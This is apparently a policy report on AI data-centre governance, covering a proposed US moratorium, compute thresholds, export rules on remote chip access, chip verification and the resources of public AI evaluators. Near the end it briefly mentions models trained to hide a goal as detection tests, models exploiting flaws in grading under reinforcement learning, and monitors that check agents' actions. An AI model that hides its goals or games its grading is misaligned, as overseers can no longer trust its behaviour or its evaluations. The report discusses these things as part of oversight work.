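- The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release.
- Workers must share in the economic gains, and policies must prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres must not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities affected must be able to reject them.

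The bill's design gives technology companies a reason to want regulation, since they could not build until Congress agreed on some. But the safety condition applies to products before release, so it would not cover a powerful model that a company used only for its own research. Congress could satisfy the bill and lift the moratorium without any check on automated AI research inside the laboratories.

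The bill has not advanced in the Senate, where LegiScan showed no action after its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). On the same day, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national moratorium (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). But a week later, the committee was still not considering one (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

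Support for a national data centre moratorium grew after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium before his party loses its majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). On 17 November a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders bill.

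The bill's chances are still poor. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again. President Trump, whose administration is promoting data centres, could also veto it. Many supporters worry more about other problems than about dangerous AI. At the November event, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of rising costs, a strained grid and pollution. A law that made data centres pay for their own power might satisfy much of this coalition without addressing AI safety.

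### How much would a halt slow AI down?

The earlier growth rates give a rough upper limit on how much building more slowly could slow AI progress. If the computation used in the largest training runs stopped growing everywhere, efficiency improvements alone would supply about 0.9 doublings a year instead of 3.2. A year of progress at the current rate would then take about three and a half years.

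An American moratorium would probably have a much smaller effect. Developers could use a larger share of their existing chips for a single training run, or train for longer, and sites abroad would keep growing. Efficiency is also probably improving faster than the small-scale test suggests, although having fewer chips for experiments would slow that improvement.

A construction limit has an advantage over a limit on pretraining loss. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pretraining loss would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A shortage of data centres would hold back pretraining, reinforcement learning and agents, because all three run on the same hardware. But it would also affect hospitals, film studios and everyone else who uses AI, whether or not their work is risky. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek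 that a nationwide moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response", though he was concerned about electricity costs, not AI safety.

### Would a halt make AI safer?

One objection is that companies would build abroad, perhaps under governments that care less about safety. The large sites planned in the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia show that this is practical. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban could work where developers depend on American chips, but it would not stop China from building with its own. Huawei's Horinger site is far smaller than Colossus 2, so China would probably need time to catch up, which a long American halt would provide.

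The bill cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in support of a pause. Both said they would support slowing down if other countries did too. The moratorium would start at once, whatever other countries did, so their statements are better evidence for an international agreement than for this bill.

Another objection is that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, which researchers call an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the pause, and companies could then apply them all at once. gw's explanation of OpenAI's loss curve describes something similar on a small scale, in which pretraining stalled for two years and then improved very quickly. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees the same problem with a limit on pretraining, because laboratories could use the time to find better training methods.

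The danger of a jump depends on what is paused. If governments paused training but let construction continue, companies would have huge data centres ready to use on the day the pause ended. If governments paused construction, companies would still have to put up the buildings afterwards, and the first one at Abilene took 16 months. Stored chips would also lose much of their value. A construction pause therefore creates less of an overhang in hardware, but it does not prevent one in algorithms.

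Opponents can also argue that safety and defence need computing power. Researchers need to run frontier models to study them, and an AI monitor that checks every action of an agent also uses chips. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download are six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. Defenders with access to the closed models have about that long to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run comparable models on their own machines.

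However, this is a better argument for changing how companies use their chips than for building more sites. Moving 3% of Anthropic's third-quarter computing budget to safety work would provide about $300 million over three months. Under a moratorium, safety researchers would have to compete with paying customers for scarce chips, and they might lose. But they already compete for chips now, and more construction does not guarantee them a larger share.

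The last reply is that a company or country far ahead of its rivals can stop to test a dangerous model without being overtaken, whereas one that is barely ahead may not dare to. This is plausible, but new data centres do not necessarily create such a lead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all getting more computing power at the same time, so the United States may gain a lead over China without any American company gaining one over the others. The leader also has to be willing to use the extra time for testing, and Pachocki's common limits would be one way to commit to that in advance.

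### Does European capacity change the risk?

The EU programme on its own is too small to change the pace of AI much. Its minimum capacity is about 3% of the capacity chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. World capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, which adds 3% in about 11 days.

The gigafactories are probably too small to produce a new frontier developer, and are more likely to help existing ones. An American company, for example, could use a gigafactory to serve its European customers and free its chips at home for research. If the sites did add developers near the frontier, AI could become more dangerous, because any agreement to slow down would be harder to reach and each developer would have less time to be careful.

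On the other view, Europe needs its own computing power to influence how others build frontier AI. A government without any has little to offer in negotiations and few people who know how large models work. The Future Society has suggested trading computing power for access to American models. Europe could extend this idea to safety by offering capacity only to developers that accept certain tests or limits. With 3% of the world's chips, it could not demand much while developers could get computing power elsewhere. It would have more influence if electricity shortages or local opposition held back construction in the United States.

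The American moratorium proposed in the Sanders bill would probably not create that opportunity. To keep buying American chips, the EU would need laws comparable to those the bill requires, including a ban on government subsidies for new AI data centres. The gigafactory programme depends on both public money and American chips.

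## Can data centres serve as points of oversight?

Checks at a large data centre can show who is using a lot of computing power, but are poorly suited to finding out whether those users are building something dangerous. The main AI safety laws use computing power to determine which developers they cover, and place few obligations on the companies that own the machines. The EU's gigafactory tender and a US rule of 19 November 2026 go further and require operators to check their customers, though both are aimed mainly at foreign threats.

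### The argument for governing AI through computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. A government can keep chips away from someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. And very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

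The construction boom has strengthened the first reason. Researchers can find the biggest sites in satellite images, and few companies can afford to build them. But the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database hold only about half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a regulator that watched only the best-known campuses would miss much of it. The supply of chips is also becoming less concentrated. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia uses Chinese chips, so an American threat to withhold Nvidia chips would not affect it.

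Researchers still disagree about how well computing power predicts risk. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss dangerous models. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but only as a first filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely. A threshold is useful if tests of the model follow, and Hooker's criticism applies mostly to laws that rely on the threshold alone.

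### What the compute thresholds require

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Three laws matter most for the sites in Europe and the United States:

| Law | Threshold | Who has the duties | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers that offer the model in the EU | Duties apply since August 2025, Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
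| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

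SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws places such duties on a company that only rents out chips. Oracle owns the hardware at Abilene, but the duties for a model trained there fall on OpenAI. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have duties because they develop models, and would have the same duties if they rented all their chips from other companies.

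### Customer checks that never became law

American politicians have tried to give cloud providers a larger role. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The AI part of the proposal came from an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The same order told companies to report any single-site cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that takes about 100,000 H100s:

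10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000

A large gigafactory at its minimum size would therefore have been close to the reporting limit if it had been in the United States. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the customer checks.

California came closer with SB 1047, a bill its legislature passed in 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its successor, SB 53, does not include these requirements.

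Customers can avoid checks in one country or state by renting data centre capacity elsewhere. But without such checks, regulators depend on developers to report that they have crossed a threshold. A cloud provider's records would give regulators a second source.

### Who may use a gigafactory?

The EU tender requires each gigafactory to screen requests for access, and the duty covers the whole site, "without exception". If Microsoft or Amazon rents part of a gigafactory and resells it, someone still has to screen the final users, even though the hyperscaler's services may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. However, each bidder designs its own screening mechanism, which experts then score, so standards could differ across all seven sites.

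The Public Governance Body is the second check. Under the European Union's gigafactory regulation of January 2026, its members represent the Commission and the countries that help pay for the site. The consortium runs the gigafactory but needs the body's approval in advance for three things:

- access agreements with foreign entities that could raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security
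- major changes in ownership, control or finances, including moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

The body will also monitor what types of users the site has and how well the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, it "may suggest" further measures under EuroHPC JU's text. That is a mild power for a body representing the governments that pay for the site, though those governments could presumably press harder when the consortium wants money for Phase 2.

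These checks are designed to protect European sovereignty and security. If a company with ties to a foreign army asks for 5,000 chips, the operator should notice, and the Public Governance Body can refuse. Now suppose a well-funded European start-up with no suspicious owners wants the same chips to train agents that automate AI research, but has no plan for controlling them. The access rules don't require the operator to ask what the agents will be able to do or how the start-up will test them.

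The Public Governance Body could interpret "security" broadly enough to include dangerous AI, but its power to approve access covers only foreign entities. The regulation also requires an annual audit report on how computing time was used, which covers only the EU's share and not the much larger commercial share. The tender lists AI safety products, such as "AI guardrails" and auditing tools, among the services that a gigafactory may offer to public administrations and small companies, but customers do not have to use them to get access.

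The AI Act still applies to anyone who trains a large model at a gigafactory and offers it in the EU. The Commission enforces the Act and sits on every Public Governance Body, so it will be unusually well placed to notice a customer whose contract covers more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Requiring operators to report such contracts to the Commission's AI Office would be a small step, and the requirement would fit naturally in the contracts that EuroHPC JU has yet to sign with the winning consortia.

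### The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The clearest current example of control through data centres comes from the United States. Chinese companies have needed a US licence to buy the most advanced chips, but they could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

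The Bureau of Industry and Security had tried other ways to control foreign data centres. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let it approve trusted data centres abroad to receive chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included the January 2025 limits on chip exports to some EU countries and also controlled the export of some model weights. The government never enforced the framework, and the new rule formally withdraws most of it, including the control on weights.

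The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its main control concerns companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It works like this:

1. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the site will provide such companies with a "significant" amount of computing power.
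2. If a site takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence.
3. Sites that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips.
4. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners.

The government decides each application individually. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an operator cannot protect itself by not asking.

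"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For eight-bit arithmetic:

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP, so the limit is about 760 chips

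GB200: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP, so the limit is 300 chips

Three hundred GB200s fill just over four racks. By EuroHPC JU's scores, the smallest gigafactory would need about 7,300 of these chips to open. Under the same assumptions as for the earlier training runs, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly a quarter of the AI Act's threshold. The rule therefore affects much smaller projects than the AI safety laws do. It covers running models as well as training them, because it counts the capacity a customer can use rather than the size of any training run.

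The second part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that companies will pass chips on to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever the customer is. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in some of the fastest-growing markets, although the American companies must still check for Chinese customers.

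Gigafactories will have to follow the rule too if they use American chips. A consortium that wanted to rent 500 GB200s to a Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary would need a US licence even if the Public Governance Body had approved the deal. Morrison Foerster notes that the control still applies to chips built into a foreign product. EuroHPC JU wants the sites to be immune from interference through foreign laws, but the US government will be able to block some of their customers. The two sides would often refuse the same customers, so the conflict may rarely come up.

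#### Does the rule work?

It is too early to tell. The rule is less than three weeks old, the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and existing sites have until February to get a licence.

The rule has clear gaps, though. It applies to chips in foreign data centres, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The bill on remote access that the House passed in January could have closed this gap. A Chinese company could also use a front company in a third country, so the checks on indirect owners are very important. Chinese companies may also be able to buy some chips directly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on certain conditions.

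The rule's purpose is national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Some of these overlap with the risks that worry AI safety researchers, but the rule treats customers according to where they are headquartered, regardless of how carefully they test their models. A developer headquartered in another country could be just as reckless and still rent unlimited chips.

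### What can an operator see?

Customer checks work best when the operator can learn what it needs from a passport, a company register and a bill. A bill also gives an upper limit on training. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days (5.18 million seconds):

20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 5.18 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is the most the chips could do in 16-bit arithmetic if they never waited for data. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator can therefore tell that the customer may have crossed the EU's threshold but probably not California's. It cannot tell from the bill whether the customer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or ran a model to answer questions for a bank.

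Electricity use and network traffic give some clues about what kind of work a data centre is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to compute and exchange results in a regular rhythm, while a chatbot's load varies with the number of people using it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers use this information to classify work without reading the customer's data. But agents, reinforcement learning and ordinary inference can look alike from outside, and a customer could disguise its workload.

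The American rule has this problem because it exempts online shops' and social media companies' commercial recommendation systems, which use the same chips as language models. An operator that rents 1,000 GB200s to a Chinese social media company needs to know whether the company is using them to recommend videos or train a chatbot. The operator can ask for a promise, which is easy to evade, or inspect the software, which many customers would refuse to allow.

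Customers would have good reasons to keep their computing private. A hospital's data is confidential, and a company's training methods may be its most valuable secret. EuroHPC JU hopes to attract sensitive work by assuring customers that nobody else can see it. Some recent chips can encrypt data while processing it, which protects customers from a dishonest operator but also makes an honest operator's checks harder. Sastry and colleagues warned that governments could abuse detailed knowledge of who computes what, and recommended leaving small users alone. A high reporting threshold would mostly achieve this, because very few users such as hospitals rent as many as 20,000 chips.

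Another problem is that some operators have a financial interest in the developer they would be checking. Meta owns the chips at Prometheus and trains its own models, so it would be checking itself. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, its main customer in Indiana. Oracle would be reluctant to report OpenAI because it needs OpenAI's payments to cover its own debts. Customer checks are therefore better for finding unknown developers than for supervising the largest ones, for which governments need their own inspectors.

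### What the thresholds miss

A compute threshold written into law stays the same while AI changes. Hess and Sieker counted 36 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be far from the frontier, so regulators will have to spend time on models that are no longer unusual.

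At the same time, the threshold lets through models that it would once have caught. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest that training has become about 1.9 times as efficient each year. If that held for large models, three years would reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability almost sevenfold:

10²⁵ ÷ 1.9³ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model as capable as those that first crossed the EU's threshold could then be trained with compute well below it. If 10²⁵ FLOP was a cautious limit in 2023, such a model may still be fairly harmless. But a specific skill, such as helping to make a biological weapon, is just as dangerous when a model can learn it with less compute.

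The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year. That would keep regulators focused on the frontier but miss models with dangerous capabilities that were trained with less compute, so a law probably also needs a test based on what a model can do.

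Post-training (later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) is another weak point. SB 53 counts a developer's later training towards its threshold. The EU gives more freedom to other companies that modify the model. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, they generally become responsible for the modified model only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. A company could therefore use 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to improve a model as large as Grok 4 without taking on the developer's duties, although that is 15 times the EU threshold for a new model. This loophole matters for the gigafactories because they will probably be best at adapting existing models.

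Inference doesn't count towards any of the three thresholds. A company that downloads a strong model and runs 100,000 copies as agents has trained nothing, but it may do more harm than one that trains a mediocre model from scratch. A capacity limit like the American rule's would cover the first company, but if it applied to everyone, it would also cover every popular website that uses AI.

A developer can also divide its work between sites. The American rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work and data over a network and operate as a unified whole. That should stop an operator from splitting one customer's chips between two connected buildings. It is less clear whether the rule would catch a customer who rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. Together those chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, if slow connections didn't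 hold them up. They would be awkward to use for pretraining but suitable for reinforcement learning or running agents. Only someone who could compare all ten companies' customer lists would see the total, and nobody is currently responsible for doing that.

### Verifying where chips are and what they do

Several groups of researchers want the chips themselves to provide the evidence. The simplest proposal is to verify their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds:

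300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it in another machine.

Location checks are close to practical use. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes the method, and in December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built software that could show where its chips were. Installation was optional, however, so smugglers would not install it. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Even a perfect check would not help with remote access, because a customer in another country can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it from its declared location.

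Checking what the chips compute is much harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed one approach in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a detailed log of its training. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the logged training to see whether the results matched. If the developer had secretly trained something else on many of the chips, some fingerprints would not match the log. Inspectors would not need to watch every chip, but they would need a reliable list of all of them, because the developer could otherwise do the secret work on undeclared chips.

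This method could show how large a training run was and whether the developer described it honestly, but not whether the model was safe. It suits training better than inference, where every customer's request is different and often private.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the options and suggested combining security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and human sources such as interviews and whistle-blowers, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once. They thought that countries could eventually verify limits on large-scale AI this way, but many of the technical parts did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined attacker.

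The owners of the gigafactories and the next American campuses are choosing their equipment now. Leaving space for monitoring devices and recording every chip's serial number would cost little compared with the chips, and both would be harder to do once the sites are full. A serial-number register needs no new technology. It would give inspectors the list of chips that Shavit's method depends on, and even without that method it would help a regulator notice if several thousand chips went missing.

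## Do public overseers have enough computing power and staff?

Public overseers probably don't have enough computing power or staff, although computing power is rarely their main constraint. The UK AI Security Institute has a larger budget than its American counterpart, but Anthropic spends more than that institute's annual budget on computing in a day. Still, a thousand modern chips would be enough for most of the work evaluators do on their own machines. To examine the strongest models, they also need specialists who know what to look for, and either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

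Oversight capacity here means people, money, computing, access to models and legal powers. Each can only partly make up for a lack of another. For example, an agency with a large computing cluster but no access to companies' models can study only the models that anyone can download. Similarly, the right to demand documents is of little use to an agency if nobody on its staff can read the code.

### Three overseers and one company

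The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The table compares the AI Office, CAISI and the British institute with Anthropic.

| | EU AI Office | US CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
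|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Over 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | No figure in NIST's budget summary | Over 100 technical staff | Thousands |
| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | $11 million in 2026, $28 million requested for 2027 | £66 million a year | Nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Computing | No share in the gigafactory tender's service mix | No separate line in NIST's budget summary | Priority access to public supercomputers | Main customer at New Carlisle (818,000 H100-equivalents), among other sites |
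| Access to models | Can demand it | By agreement with developers | By agreement, including before release | Its own, including unreleased ones |
| Legal powers | Can order changes and fine developers | None of its own | Works by agreement | Not applicable |

Anthropic's spending, which Epoch AI reported, works out as follows:

$10 billion ÷ (92 days × 24 hours) ≈ $4.5 million an hour

At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would last about two and a half hours, and the British institute's about 20 hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, because testing a model costs far less than building it and serving millions of customers. But it does show how much money the overseers must compete with when they try to hire the same people.

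Only some of the AI Office's staff enforce the AI Act's rules. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* takes both figures from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The other hundred or so include people working on robotics, health and innovation policy, which have their own units on the Commission's organisation chart. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units that enforce the rules have 71 people, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available in 2027.

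That would make 111 people, if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

Filling the posts may be the harder part. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed. It had attracted some strong researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute, though hiring from the institute weakened another public overseer.

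The AI Office does have authority. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission request documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office can also buy expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

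CAISI is based in the same country as most frontier developers, but it has about an eighth of the British institute's money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million, while NIST's total laboratory funding would fall from $844 million to $729 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), which would roughly match the British institute's budget.

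CAISI can test models because developers agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The administration has since written a framework for evaluating models, but Fortune (2026) reported that it was voluntary and that the White House would not publish it.

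CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Sen. Budd (2026)).

The US government can still act. Its June order cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models was more drastic than anything the AI Office has done. But the quality of such orders depends on the technical advice behind them, much of which should come from CAISI.

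### What evaluators need chips for

How much computing power a government tester needs depends on where the model runs. The tester normally has no copy of a closed model's weights, so it sends its questions to the developer's machines. This requires a generous usage allowance but no cluster of its own. The tester does need its own chips to run models whose weights anyone can download, and to develop its own tools and experiments.

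The most common job is running tests at scale. An evaluator might have an AI agent try many times to break into a practice network and record how often it succeeds. The result depends on how long the agent is allowed to work. In July 2026 the British institute warned that lower-budget tests can understate the danger of a model's hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

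Suppose an evaluator sets 200 tasks, allows ten attempts at each, and gives every attempt 10 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens:

200 tasks × 10 attempts × 10 million tokens × $10 per million = $200,000

If the evaluator allows 100 million tokens per attempt, the bill for testing one model for one kind of risk is $2 million, or 18% of CAISI's annual budget. The developer may waive the charge, but it would then be deciding how much testing the government can do.

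Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and it requires access to the model's weights. Holding a large model in memory takes few chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 would hold the model and 16 would run it with a little room to spare.

Building the tools takes more computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of small networks that split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. Training them took a little over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could do that in about two days. Gemma Scope covers only small models, and similar tools for a frontier model would need much more computation.

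Evaluators also retrain open models, for example to find out how easily someone could remove the safeguards. In other tests, they train a model to hide a goal and then check whether their detection methods find it. Tens or hundreds of chips are usually enough for this kind of fine-tuning.

Only repeating a frontier training run from the start clearly needs a giant site. On 1,000 H100s, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 40 years. A public overseer has little reason to attempt this, because it would be very expensive and would add another frontier model to the world. Large-scale reinforcement learning is a harder, intermediate case. Some unwanted behaviours, such as exploiting flaws in the grading, may appear only when a developer applies a lot of it to a strong model, so researchers who can run only small experiments could miss them.

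### What the EU will buy

The EU's off-take contracts will give public bodies computing time at every gigafactory, and on paper it suits evaluators fairly well. EuroHPC JU divides the services into three layers:

- **Layer 1** is managed access to the machines themselves, for experts who want to install their own software.
- **Layer 2** adds ready-made development tools, such as programming environments, experiment tracking and automatic scaling for models in use. It is for researchers and developers.
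- **Layer 3** is finished AI services, including models that the operator already hosts. It is for public administrations and small companies.

In Lot 1, the medium class, half the public computing time is for Layer 2 (with Layer 1 included) and half is for Layer 3. In Lot 2, the split is 60/40. The public buyers can shift these splits by up to 10% in the first contract and change them again in later ones. An interpretability team would want Layers 1 and 2 because it needs access to the model's internals, which a finished service normally hides.

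Public bodies have only a best-efforts promise of access to a single very large block of machines, at a time both sides agree on. Most evaluation work doesn't need such a block, because testers can split the work into thousands of separate attempts, but a large training experiment is harder to divide.

The service mix reserves no computing time for safety research or the AI Office. The EU and the participating states decide who uses the time they have bought, so they could still give some to either. But safety researchers and the AI Office would be competing with the universities, ministries and small companies that the programme is supposed to help.

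A reserved 1% of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 1,000 H100-equivalents around the clock:

1,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 million H100-hours a year

At the illustrative price of €2 an hour used earlier, this would cost about €17.5 million a year, more than CAISI's whole 2026 budget. For training, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

1,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year

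A team that used all its computing power for a year could train one model just above the AI Act's threshold. It would do better to use that power for tools, fine-tuning experiments and tests. If each test agent needed one H100-equivalent, the team could run 1,000 agents continuously.

In Phase 1 the site might have only 40,000 H100-equivalents, so 1% would be 400. That is about 9% of the computing time that €400 million of public money would buy over five years at the same price. This share is noticeable but hardly excessive for a programme that EuroHPC JU says should produce "secure and trustworthy AI".

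Public overseers may be able to get computing power more cheaply from operators with spare capacity. The Future Society suggests that these operators could sell it at a discount as interruptible time, offer it to the public sector, or hold it in a "geostrategic reserve". Interruptible time would suit a lot of evaluation work, which can stop and restart, but not tests that have to finish before a model's scheduled release.

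The AI Office could not run Claude or GPT at a gigafactory, however much computing time it had there, unless the developer agreed to copy the model's weights to the site. For closed models, the office's legal right to evaluate them matters far more than its computing power.

### Public research computing in Britain and the United States

Britain has gone furthest in giving its testers computing power. The AI Security Institute has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource in 2025 was Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips of about the same generation and speed as the H100. Stargate Abilene has almost 190 times as much computing power, but judging by the jobs described above, Isambard-AI is big enough for nearly everything an evaluator would want to do with an open model.

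The closest American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers and for credits donated by companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, an amount Anthropic now spends on computing in about 24 days.

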